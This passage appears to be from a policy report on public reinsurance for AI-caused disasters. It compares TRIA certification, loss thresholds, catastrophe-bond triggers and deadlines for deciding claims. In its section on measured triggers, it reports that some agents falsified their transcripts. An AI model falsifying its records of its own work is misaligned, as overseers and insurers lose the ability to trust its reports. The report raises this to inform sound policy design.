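The Treasury must later recover much of what it pays through surcharges on commercial insurance. If insurers' unreimbursed losses are below a set amount, about $53.3 billion in 2025, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the shortfall, up to 140 percent of what it paid. In the example above, if the attack cost the whole market $6 billion and the Treasury paid only the $0.4 billion, it would collect $0.56 billion. Even insurers with no claims would have to add the surcharge. For losses of this size, policyholders rather than taxpayers bear the cost, spread over time.

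An AI scheme that copied the 20 percent deductible would have to specify which premiums count. If it counts all commercial premiums, the insurer in the example has a deductible of $0.8 billion. If it counts only premiums for policies that cover AI by name, the same insurer might have collected $50 million, so its deductible would be $10 million and the state would pay $1.03 billion of the $1.3 billion. Many AI losses fall under older policies that do not mention AI, so under the narrower base insurers would pass claims on those policies to the state without counting the premiums they had collected for them. FDD would let the Treasury set the deductible and federal share for a cyber program by regulation, because that market is still small. It would also set the threshold as a share of the market's premiums.

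### Insured loss, economic loss or deaths

TRIA measures size by insured loss, which suits a scheme that reimburses insurers because they can document what they owe and auditors can check it. But insured loss depends on how many victims had bought insurance. FDD cites a White House estimate that cyber incidents cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, while American insurers received only about $3 billion of cyber claims in 2023. The figures are from different years, but the gap is much too wide for that to explain it. An AI disaster that ruined thousands of uninsured shops could therefore fall below a threshold based on insured loss.

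Economic loss would include those shops, and it comes closer to what people mean by a catastrophe. But it is harder to establish, because nobody files a claim for an uninsured loss. Officials would have to estimate it from surveys and models, and an insurer could reasonably object if its reimbursement depended on an estimate of other people's losses. If a disaster passed an economic threshold but caused few insured losses, the state would owe insurers very little. Economic loss is more useful for deciding on other aid, such as the loan guarantee the British government provided after the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

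Deaths are usually quicker to count than financial losses, and a statute that ignored them could seem callous. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, said the Centre had rated the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, as a mid-level event. He still considered it one of the most serious recent attacks on Britain because of its effect on people (Infosecurity Magazine, *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*).

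A death toll, however, is a poor guide to whether insurers need help. If an AI system killed 60 hospital patients by giving them the wrong dose, the claims would be mainly for medical malpractice, which TRIA does not cover, and private insurers could probably pay them. The test case has no deaths and $6.0 billion of insured losses. A scheme that reinsures insurers should base its threshold on insured loss and leave the other measures to programs that help victims directly.

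### Losses that keep changing

Insured loss has several meanings because TRIA does not define "losses". According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the reserves an insurer might count include bulk reserves, which are formula-based estimates that allow for claims nobody has reported yet.

Suppose an attack leads customers to claim $9 million. After two months, insurers have paid $2 million, reserved $2.5 million for claims they are examining and set aside $1.5 million in bulk reserves.

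| What counts as a loss | Total | Above the $5 million floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $2.0 million | No |
| Payments and reserves for particular claims | $4.5 million | No |
| Payments and all reserves | $6.0 million | Yes |
| Everything customers have claimed | $9.0 million | Yes |

The Treasury's later rule settles part of this by counting amounts subject to payment under eligible policies, but it does not say how to treat claims that are still uncertain when the Secretary has to decide. With a $5 million threshold, that uncertainty would rarely matter in a true catastrophe, but with a threshold in the billions, it would matter in the cases an AI scheme was designed to cover.

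Liability claims make the problem much worse. A business that loses income usually tells its insurer within weeks, whereas a person injured by a faulty product may not sue for years. Suppose an AI design tool miscalculates how much weight the roofs of 300 warehouses can carry. Two roofs fall in the first year, and insurers owe $80 million. Over the next five years, engineers find cracks in many of the others, and lawsuits raise the total to $1.1 billion. A scheme with a $500 million threshold that decided after one year would refuse to certify the event. If that decision were final, as it is under TRIA, insurers could not ask again once the losses had grown.

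Some injury claims take a long time even when the disaster is sudden. Insurance Services Office told the Treasury that it would take at least six months to estimate workers' compensation losses with fairly high confidence. The Treasury cited such delays when it argued against a fixed deadline for certification. Having no deadline protects accuracy, but it makes shops with simple claims for lost sales wait for the slowest lawsuits.

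It would be better if the early test counted only losses that policyholders suffer themselves, which insurers can estimate within weeks. If that total fell below the threshold, officials could record that the event had not yet qualified, then reopen the question if liability claims later raised the total above it. Insurers would face some uncertainty for years, but they already do with their own liability reserves.

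### Who could count the losses?

The Treasury already asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. For the 2026 scenario, an attack on data centers in Virginia and a cloud provider, it gives them precise coordinates for an aircraft crash and has them assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Each insurer estimates its total losses, whether they exceed its deductible, and how much it and the government would pay. An outside organization collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

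This exercise, known as the data call, began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. At least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The entire terrorism program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI, but accept that AI disasters may be much larger and less predictable than a single attack in Virginia.

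The data call estimates losses from hypothetical events, so it could help set an AI threshold but could not show whether a real event had passed it. After a disaster, it would help mainly because insurers would already know what to report. In 2015, the U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote that insurers should know the categories and format of the data before an attack occurs. For AI, insurers could best prepare by recording which policyholders depend on which model or agent.

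Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grew out of the insurance industry's difficulty in defining a systemic cyber loss, rates real incidents on a scale from Category 1 to Category 5, like the one used for hurricanes. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* puts the bottom of the scale at a cost of £100 million and the top category above £5 billion. The rating also depends on how many organizations the incident affected. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), an organization counts if the incident cost its British operations at least £1,000.

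The Centre's analysts add up six kinds of cost, including lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and suppliers' lost business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Computer Weekly reports that they also compare the incident with earlier ones and talk to victims, lawyers, investigators and insurers' claims staff. The technical committee aims to publish a rating within 30 days, but this is not a fixed deadline.

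| Incident | Rating | Estimated cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, April 2025 | Category 2 | £270 million to £440 million | Two retailers, with effects on suppliers and partners |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Category 3 | £1.9 billion | More than 5,000 other organizations |

The Centre assessed only these two events in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. It described the retail attacks as "narrow and deep", whereas the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was "shallow and broad" because it affected many businesses a little. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports the Centre's view that Britain had not yet suffered an event that was both deep and broad. An AI agent could cause the first such event by corrupting the systems of thousands of companies.

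The ratings correct for the publicity an attack receives. In a 2024 trial, the Centre reviewed the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which affected more than 2,000 organizations and exposed the data of about 64 million people. Computer Weekly reports that some of the most talked-about attacks turned out not to be the most damaging to the British economy. A similar check could help officials who must certify a disaster in its first weeks, when it is prominent in the news.

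The Centre's ratings are not enough to decide what the state owes. They estimate the cost to the British economy, while payments from a public layer would depend on what insurers must pay. The estimates can also be too wide to show whether losses passed a threshold. For the two retailers, the top of the range is 63 percent above the bottom, and a threshold of £300 million would have fallen inside it. The rating came out on June 20, at least seven weeks after the attacks, and the Centre still has to check its early estimates against later data. A similar body for AI could group the losses into events and estimate their size, while the Treasury got the exact figures from insurers.

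### Applying the windows to the test case

In the test case, insurers owe $3.5 billion for days 1 to 3, $1.5 billion for days 4 to 7 and $1.0 billion for days 8 and 9. Suppose an AI layer covers only single events above $3 billion and then applies TRIA's deductible and federal share. The insurer with the $0.8 billion deductible owes $1.3 billion of the $6.0 billion, spread over the nine days in the same proportions as the market's losses.

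| Grouping rule | Market losses in the qualifying event | The insurer's losses in it | The state pays the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in control | $3.5 billion | $0.76 billion | Nothing |
| 72-hour windows | $3.5 billion | $0.76 billion | Nothing |
| 168-hour windows | $5.0 billion | $1.08 billion | $0.23 billion |
| Common cause, with no window | $6.0 billion | $1.30 billion | $0.40 billion |

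A 72-hour window closes at the end of day 3, which happens to be when the attackers lose access. The next two windows together contain $2.5 billion, so neither can exceed the $3 billion threshold. A 168-hour window closes at the end of day 7, leaving the last $1.0 billion in a second event that is too small to qualify. If the threshold were $4 billion, the 72-hour rule would produce no qualifying event. With TRIA's low floor and yearly total, the insurer would receive the full $0.4 billion under either rule, because every window would qualify and officials would add the losses together.

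The table dates each loss by the harmful change that caused it. The reasoning in *Covéa* could move some losses to an earlier date. If the agent changed a company's systems on day 2 and again on day 5, the company may have a single loss that first occurred on day 2. Suppose $0.6 billion of the later losses belong to companies like this. The first 72-hour window would then contain $4.1 billion, and the insurer's share would be $0.89 billion, enough for the state to pay about $70 million. To apply this reasoning, officials would need logs of which customers' systems the agent had changed by the end of day 3.

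## Could a measured trigger replace an official decision?

An official who must certify a disaster can delay or decide for political reasons, and under TRIA no court can review the decision. A trigger based on a number seems to avoid these problems. The state would pay once losses across the market passed a set amount, or once an instrument recorded a severe enough event, and nobody would have to decide what kind of disaster it was.

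### Claims worth half the market's premiums

FDD's 2026 comment to the Treasury recommends an aggregate loss trigger for cyber insurance "rather than a certification mechanism" because cyber and terrorism insurance have different problems. TRIA restored terrorism cover, which insurers had largely stopped selling, and almost all terrorism risk is catastrophic. Cyber insurers pay ordinary claims every day, and FDD wants the government to help only when losses are correlated across the whole market. Total claims are better evidence of that correlation than the attacker's motive.

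In a 2025 paper for FDD, Leiserson suggests setting the amount as a share of premiums. Insurers usually define a catastrophe by its frequency, such as a loss they expect once in 100 years. Leiserson thinks cyber claims records are too short for this, and that old records become less reliable as attackers gain more systems to target. As an illustration, he says a single incident would seem catastrophic if it produced claims equal to 50 percent of premiums "across the entire market". The Treasury would choose the actual percentage by regulation.

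The paper does not specify whether the entire market is American or worldwide. It puts worldwide cyber premiums at more than $14 billion, and Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) gives a newer estimate of more than $16 billion for 2025. For the United States, *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports about $9.5 billion in 2025, a figure from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives the exact total as $9.46 billion, of which US insurers collected $7.46 billion and foreign insurers the rest.

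The table applies the 50 percent illustration to the test case.

| Premiums that count | Threshold | All nine days ($6.0 billion) | Days 1 to 7 ($5.0 billion) | Days 1 to 3 ($3.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2025 paper ($14 billion) | $7.0 billion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Worldwide, newer estimate ($16 billion) | $8.0 billion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| United States, all insurers ($9.46 billion) | $4.73 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail |
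| United States, US insurers only ($7.46 billion) | $3.73 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail |

With the worldwide figure of $14 billion, the disaster is $1.0 billion below the threshold at which the state pays, but $1.27 billion above it with the latest US figure.

A federal scheme would more naturally use US premiums, because American policyholders would repay the Treasury through surcharges. It should then count only American losses. If more than $1.27 billion of the test case's losses, about a fifth of the total, fell under policies sold abroad, the remaining losses would be too small to qualify.

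An AI scheme would have more trouble choosing which premiums to count, as it would for insurers' deductibles. Suppose policies that cover AI by name bring in $200 million a year. Half of that is $100 million, which one moderately bad failure could exceed. Counting every policy eligible under TRIA would make the trigger much harder to reach. Webel puts insurers' combined deductibles at $63 billion. Those deductibles are 20 percent of premiums, so eligible premiums would be about $315 billion. Half of that is more than $157 billion, about 26 times the insured loss in the test case.

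The threshold would also move with prices. According to Leiserson, worldwide cyber premiums rose from about $6.5 billion to $13.9 billion in 2021 and 2022, after a surge in ransomware claims. A threshold set at half of premiums would have risen from $3.25 billion to $6.95 billion, so a $6.0 billion loss would have qualified at the start of the rise but not at the end. In 2025, American insurers cut their prices while the number of policies rose by 33 percent. Such cuts hold the threshold down even as insurers take on more customers. Leiserson suggests using a five-year average of premiums to cap the program's payments, and the same average would steady the threshold.

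He would also leave out incidents of $50 billion or more, because they would probably need special government action. That limit suits a program for what he calls small catastrophes, but an AI scheme that copied it would exclude the disasters that private insurers are least able to bear.

### What the total leaves to judgment

Losses from a single incident must meet Leiserson's 50 percent threshold. Hinton reports that the US cyber market's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was 48.7 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. Without this requirement, a trigger that counted all of a year's claims would have paid out in 2025 for mostly unrelated losses.

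Someone must therefore assign claims to an incident, and Leiserson gives that job to his board of experts. In the test case, with a threshold of $4.73 billion, the state pays if the board counts all nine days but not if it counts only the days when the attackers had access. The board still has an easier task than the Treasury Secretary has under TRIA, because it does not need to know who the attackers were or what they wanted.

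This approach would help an AI scheme less. Leiserson's program would cover cyber losses in general, so its board would not need to ask whether AI caused them. Under a scheme limited to AI, no one could calculate the total until someone had decided which claims were AI losses. In the earlier example of criminals who use AI to attack a payroll service, the total could be nothing, $4 billion or $6 billion, depending on the causation rule. An aggregate loss trigger can determine whether a disaster is large enough, but officials or experts would still have to decide whether AI caused it and which claims belong together.

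### Bonds for AI disasters

Private investors face the same problem when they agree to pay for a disaster. Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the company would use some or all of the money for payouts, and the investors would lose that amount.

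Reti and Weil assume that investors can expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. They add four to six times that for uncertainty, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of its cover each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only about 8 percent of the insured loss in the test case, although Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each developer's rate would also depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so more dangerous developers would pay more.

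They describe three triggers and a combination of two of them.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Result in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court awards damages | Nothing for years, and perhaps nothing from the developer's bond if the court blames only the deployer |
| Measured event | A measurement passes a set level, such as the resources an AI system has gained access to on its own | Possibly a payment within days, depending on the measurement |
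| Industry loss total | AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Payment without deciding which company was at fault |
| Escrow, then court | A measurement moves the money to a neutral account, and a court finding of liability releases it | Money set aside early, but no payment until the court rules |

Reti and Weil describe court awards as accurate but slow, and measured events as faster but difficult to specify. A trigger based on an industry total (an index trigger) avoids disputes over which company was responsible. However, it spreads the cost of one developer's failure across all developers, which weakens each one's reason to be careful.

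The escrow arrangement protects victims if the developer later runs out of money, but it does not pay them sooner. It would suit a bond that covers a developer's liability but would work badly for public reinsurance, because insurers would have to wait for a court even when the claims they had paid did not depend on liability.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A parametric trigger, which depends on a physical or technical measurement, creates basis risk: it may pay when losses are small or fail to pay when they are large. The World Bank's pandemic cover had this problem. In July 2017, the Bank arranged $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries through bonds and similar contracts with insurers. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus outbreak:

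- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the eligible countries

The COVID-19 outbreak did not meet the payout conditions when they were first checked on April 9, 2020, according to Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic four weeks earlier. On April 17, AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that checked the conditions, reported that the outbreak now met all of them. The cover paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, which consisted of all $150 million of one class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the other. The last of the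 money reached the 64 recipient countries by September 30.

Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the cover returned more than it cost. But it paid nothing for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, although the Bank had created the program in response to an earlier Ebola crisis. Congo did receive $61.4 million from a separate fund. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that a committee could use this fund for outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' strict criteria. A discretionary decision therefore covered part of what the measured trigger did not. The Bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

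The trigger also depended on the quality of countries' reporting. When COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the world total. Countries that test few people report few cases, however many people are ill. An AI trigger based on companies' incident reports would have the same weakness, because a deployer that hardly monitored its agents would report few incidents.

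### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Storm data are much better. Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond of 2024 relied on the US National Hurricane Center's reports of a hurricane's path and central pressure. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The bond divided the area around the island into boxes and paid if a storm's central pressure was below a box's threshold when it crossed that box.

In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica and caused about $200 million in damage and other losses, but the bond paid nothing. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reports thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars for the two boxes that Beryl is thought to have crossed. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometers further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. But Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's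 told Fortune that the pressure was only one or two millibars too high (*Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024).

The V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, called the trigger too rigid. Meenan disagrees that this was basis risk. The bond was meant for losses expected about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was roughly Jamaica's fifth most costly storm in 25 years, relative to the size of the economy. The government also had other money for smaller disasters, including a $26.9 million payment from a regional insurance pool and a credit line with $207 million available. The World Bank told Fortune that a bond that paid out more often would have cost more.

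Meenan's argument is persuasive, since a trigger designed for extreme storms should not pay for lesser ones. But Jamaica could accept narrowly missing a payout because it had several other sources of money. If an AI disaster fell just short of the trigger for a public layer, insurers might have nothing else above their private reinsurance.

The same bond's trigger worked quickly and correctly the following year. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, and nine days later AIR Worldwide confirmed that the government would receive the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). *Record $24.7B ILS Issuance Drives 2025 Market Growth* (2026) puts the physical damage at almost $9 billion, so even the full payout covered less than 2 percent of it.

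In May 2026, Jamaica bought $200 million of storm coverage through a new bond that pays 30 to 100 percent of that amount, depending on the storm's strength. A storm that barely qualifies still brings $60 million, while a slightly weaker one brings nothing. Investors receive a margin of 6.75 percent a year for an expected loss of 2.48 percent. They may charge much more for a risk they cannot model well. For AI, Reti and Weil estimate 10 to 14 percent, with an expected loss of only 2 percent.

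### Cyber and cloud-outage bonds

Most cyber catastrophe bonds do not use measured triggers. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists bonds issued up to September 2024 that transferred about $800 million of cyber risk. Most pay according to the sponsoring insurer's own losses from one occurrence, as Beazley's $210 million bond of September 2024 does. This leaves little basis risk, but investors must wait while the insurer works out its claims. A $50 million Swiss Re bond of December 2023 pays according to industry-wide losses instead. Artemis reports two more deals in late 2025, $300 million for Beazley and $150 million for Chubb. Chubb's was the first cyber bond to cover total losses over a year.

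The exception is Cumulus Re, a series of bonds that pay out after a long cloud outage. The reinsurer Hannover Re sponsors them. The first bond, in 2024, provided $13.75 million and was then the only cyber bond with a parametric trigger, according to Artemis (2025). It did not pay out in its first year. A $20 million bond followed in 2025 and a $35 million one in April 2026. The latest bond covers sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in named parts of the United States and Europe, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). Parametrix structured the bonds and also monitors cloud services.

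Amazon's cloud service failed for up to 12 hours on October 20, 2025. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites an estimate that the outage affected more than 70,000 organizations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. Parametrix said in Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) that the outage was not serious enough to count as a catastrophe under the bond.

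Whether that was basis risk depends on Hannover Re's own losses. If they were small, the trigger worked. If many of its customers had insured businesses in the affected region, Hannover Re could have owed large claims and received nothing. But an industry-loss trigger would have been hard to apply early on, because the highest loss estimate was 15 times the lowest, while the length of the outage was much easier to establish.

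### What could officials measure in an AI disaster?

A cloud outage is easy to measure because anyone can send the service a request and see whether it responds. Harmful behavior by an AI agent is harder to observe from outside, since the agent may appear to work normally while it damages customers' systems.

Leung and colleagues list four events that might trigger an AI catastrophe bond: an outage, a rollback (a return to an earlier version of a model), a suspension of the model, and claims above a set amount. The table also includes the number of businesses whose systems an agent changed without permission.

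| Measurement | Who would report it | How someone could distort it | Result in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of outage | Outside monitors | An attacker floods the service with requests | No payment, because the agent kept running |
| Rollback | Developer | The developer calls the change an ordinary update | Probably no payment, because the facts establish no fault in the model |
| Suspension | Developer or deployer | A company stops the service early or late to affect the payment | Perhaps a payment on day 9, if the deployer stopped the agent then |
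| Businesses with unauthorized changes | Deployer and its customers | A company hides logs, or an attacker creates fake customers | Payment if enough businesses report changes |
| Insured claims | Insurers | Insurers set aside too much for future claims | Payment if $6.0 billion exceeds the threshold |

The first two measurements could fail to detect a disaster at all, and both could also trigger a payment when losses were small. For example, if a developer withdrew a model for a day because it gave rude answers, a rollback trigger would lead to a payment, although few customers would have lost money.

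An AI developer can often influence both an event and the record of it, whereas Jamaica's government could not change the pressure of a hurricane. Under Reti and Weil's bonds, a developer would benefit from a payment and might report a doubtful event as a catastrophe. If AI companies had to repay the state through surcharges, the developer would instead have a reason to report less. A fixed threshold makes both problems worse because everyone knows in advance which result to aim for or avoid.

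A criminal could also profit by betting against an AI company's shares, or against the bond if investors could trade it, and then keeping the service down until the outage passed the threshold. The criminal could inflate a count of affected businesses by opening thousands of accounts and directing a hijacked agent to damage them. Counting only businesses with an insurance policy that predated the attack would make this harder. The agents could also corrupt the record. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts in July 2026, which is a good reason not to rely on one company's logs.

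Counting affected businesses seems the best of the technical measurements, because it tracks how far the harm spreads and several parties can check it. But it doesn't measure how much each business loses, so an agent that changed the font on 50,000 websites would score higher than one that shut down 500 factories. Weighting each business by its insured income would help, although officials would then need data from insurers as well as the deployer's logs.

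### The data that a trigger would need

Leung and colleagues conclude that no accepted parametric trigger exists for AI, which is why nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond. Unlike hurricanes, foundation model failures have no natural scale of severity. A provider's outage, rollback or report on its own failure may have little connection with what insurers owe. When they compare possible structures for sharing the risk, Leung and colleagues pair a government backstop with both official certification and a threshold for total insured losses.

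To build an AI trigger, researchers would need to match technical measurements with insured losses from the same incidents. For each incident, they would record how long it lasted, how many businesses it reached, what the agents changed and what insurers eventually paid. They could then check whether any measurement predicted the payments. To estimate how losses would grow if more businesses depended on the failed model, they would also need to know which policyholders used it, including those that suffered no loss.

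Insurers have published little data on AI claims. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurance products they studied had a public record of how its claims developed over time. Two of the main specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had offered AI liability cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but does not publish separate loss figures for it. Public databases of AI incidents help show which failures are common, but not what they cost insurers. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators collect claims data. FDD would require insurers that join the cyber program it proposes to share anonymous data, ideally with details of each customer's security.

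A few years of data would still contain few catastrophes. If an event has the same yearly probability as the storms that Jamaica's 2024 bond covered, about 2.3 percent, the chance of seeing one in three years is about 7 percent. Researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller failures while the models and their uses kept changing.

Until such data exist, a measurement could trigger an advance payment but should not determine the final amount. This would reverse Reti and Weil's escrow arrangement by releasing some money first and settling the dispute afterwards. In the test case, the insurer with $1.3 billion in claims would receive $400 million from the state if all nine days counted as one event. The state could advance a quarter of that, $100 million, once enough businesses had confirmed unauthorized changes. If officials later decided that the disaster did not qualify, the insurer would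 have to repay the advance.

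## Who should decide, how fast, and with what right of challenge?

An advance payment reduces the harm from a slow decision, but someone must still decide. No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism, so the best American evidence about the process comes from a bombing on which the Secretary never announced a decision.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two brothers set off homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror the next day, and police kept part of a major shopping street closed for more than a week.

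Treasury said repeatedly that the Secretary had made no determination, but did not say whether it was reviewing the bombing. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) reports that officials had reviewed it internally. Massachusetts insurance officials put losses under eligible policies at $2.1 million, below the $5 million certification floor, so the Secretary could not have certified the attack. The total was probably small partly because it excludes health insurance, which would have paid for much of the treatment of the injured.

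Insurers did not know the total losses at the time. Many of them thought the bombing was plainly terrorism, and they could not tell whether Treasury considered the losses too small or had doubts about the brothers' purpose.

Treasury's silence mattered because many policies rely on its decision to define terrorism. In a hypothetical case, two restaurants near the finish line each lost $40,000 of income while the street was closed. One had bought terrorism cover, while the other had declined it and had a policy that excluded certified acts of terrorism.

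| What Treasury does | Restaurant with terrorism cover | Restaurant that declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies the bombing | The insurer pays | The insurer can refuse the claim |
| Announces that it will not certify | The insurer pays if the ordinary policy covers the loss | The insurer pays if the ordinary policy covers the loss |
| Says nothing | The insurer may delay | The insurer may delay |

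A certificate would therefore have hurt the second restaurant. The insurer might not have received federal money either, because Treasury pays nothing unless the year's certified losses exceed $200 million. If an attack causes $7 million of losses, certification releases insurers from the claims of customers who declined terrorism cover and costs Treasury nothing. Those customers have the most to lose from the decision, yet TRIA gives them no right to be heard.

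Insurers told GAO that waiting for Treasury's certification decision could also make them break state claims rules and their own contracts. By the end of 2014, 47 states had adopted some form of a model rule that gives an insurer 21 days to decide a claim after receiving proof of the loss. Treasury officials replied that insurers can get more time while they investigate. Reinsurers may also delay payment, because they often pay only after the insurer has paid, and some reinsurance contracts cover only terrorism that Treasury has certified.

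Treasury's procedure explains the silence, because it starts with an internal review that officials can end without telling anyone. In that review, a team prepares a brief for the Secretary. By March 2020, no event had gone on to the formal review, which requires public notices.

GAO also found that the departments disagreed about who would supply the evidence. The Justice Department said that, when asked, it provides information about an attacker's motives within 24 hours of an event. Treasury expected similar help from the Department of Homeland Security, but officials in the office it had chosen there said they would report only on matters related to their program, which limits the liability of companies selling antiterrorism technology. GAO recommended that Treasury announce when it is considering an event and sign written agreements with both departments, and Treasury agreed.

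Treasury's payment system was much better prepared than its certification process, which had no deadline for a decision. A contractor must open a website for insurers' claims within seven business days of certification, and it said it had tested the system more than 40 times since 2004.

### The argument over deadlines

Congress asked Treasury in 2015 to study whether certification should have a deadline. Seven of the nine written comments that the U.S. Department of the Treasury received favored one or thought one reasonable. The main proposals were:

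| Who proposed it | Time to decide | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Actuaries | Less than 30 days | None mentioned in Treasury's account |
| American Insurance Association | Preliminary decision in 15 days, final decision in 30 | Yes, if the facts are incomplete |
| Lloyd's | 60 days from the event | Yes |
| Three insurance and reinsurance associations, jointly | 60 days from the event | Repeated periods of 45 days |
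| RIMS, an association of risk managers | 60 to 90 days from the event | 30 days |
| Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers | Up to 90 days | None mentioned in Treasury's account |

Treasury rejected a fixed deadline for certification, arguing that nobody can know in advance how long a criminal investigation will take and that the Secretary should not interfere with one. Insurers may also need months to estimate their losses. Because certification is final, a Secretary who had to decide by a certain day could not correct the decision when better evidence arrived.

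The argument about finality is the strongest, but it applies only to a deadline for a final decision. A wrong preliminary decision need not do lasting damage if officials can reverse it. Treasury listed the American Insurance Association's two-step proposal in a footnote and did not discuss it separately. Most of the other proposals allowed extensions, so few people had asked for the "rigid" timeline that Treasury objected to.

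Treasury also pointed out that the comments about Boston gave no evidence of instability in the insurance market, but losses of $2.1 million could hardly have destabilized it. A long silence after a $6 billion disaster could do much more damage, because small insurers might run out of cash.

Britain's Treasury has a deadline for certifying an attack, which was originally 10 days. British officials told GAO that they extended it to 21 days in 2015 so that police would have enough time to determine whether an attack was terrorism.

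### The 2026 renewal bills

TRIA expires on December 31, 2027. Both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it through 2034, but only the House bill is known to include deadlines.

Representative Mike Flood introduced the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in January 2026. The original bill would have raised the certification floor to $25 million and barred certification more than 90 days after Treasury's public notice. By March, the bill set the new floor at $10 million, starting in 2029, according to the House committee's report. Treasury then asked for more flexible timing, according to APPA, the trade association for publicly owned electric utilities. The House passed the amended bill 373 to 15 on June 29, according to *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026).

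The text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets these rules:

- Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days of starting to determine whether to certify an act.
- The Secretary must finish within 90 days of the notice.
- If there is too little information, the Secretary can extend the process to as late as 365 days after the damage occurred.
- If the Secretary has not certified the act by the deadline, nobody can certify it later.
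- Certification is irrevocable.

If an attack occurred on March 1, 2030, and the Secretary started the process on April 1, the notice would be due by May 1 and the decision by July 30. An extension could last until March 1, 2031. The Secretary would not have to announce a refusal, but if Treasury published a notice about an act and then did not certify it, Treasury would have to explain why in a report to Congress.

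These rules might have changed nothing in Boston. They do not require the Secretary to start the process, and the committee says the 30-day notice requirement only puts an existing regulation into statute. If Treasury still treats its internal review as coming before the process, it could review another bombing and drop the matter without telling insurers.

The final deadline also has a drawback, because it can pass before anyone knows how large the losses are. In the earlier example of an AI design tool that miscalculates roof loads, most of the claims arrive years after the first roof falls, so a one-year limit would rule out certification. For a disaster that lasts several days, the deadline also depends on which day counts as the date of the damage, and the bill leaves that to the Secretary.

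Flood said the higher floor would keep up with inflation and protect taxpayers. It is worth roughly what $5 million was worth in 2002. But it would save taxpayers little, since an attack that costs $7 million would rarely lead to a federal payment anyway. Businesses that declined terrorism cover would benefit more, because an attack of that size could no longer trigger the exclusions in their policies.

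As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's simpler bill, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the program and move the dates for collecting surcharges, but it set no deadlines and left the floor at $5 million. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on September 28, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two chambers still differed on key thresholds. As of September 29, 2026, they had not agreed on a single text, so neither bill had become law. Insurers hoped for a signature by the end of the year.

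### Choosing a decision-maker for AI

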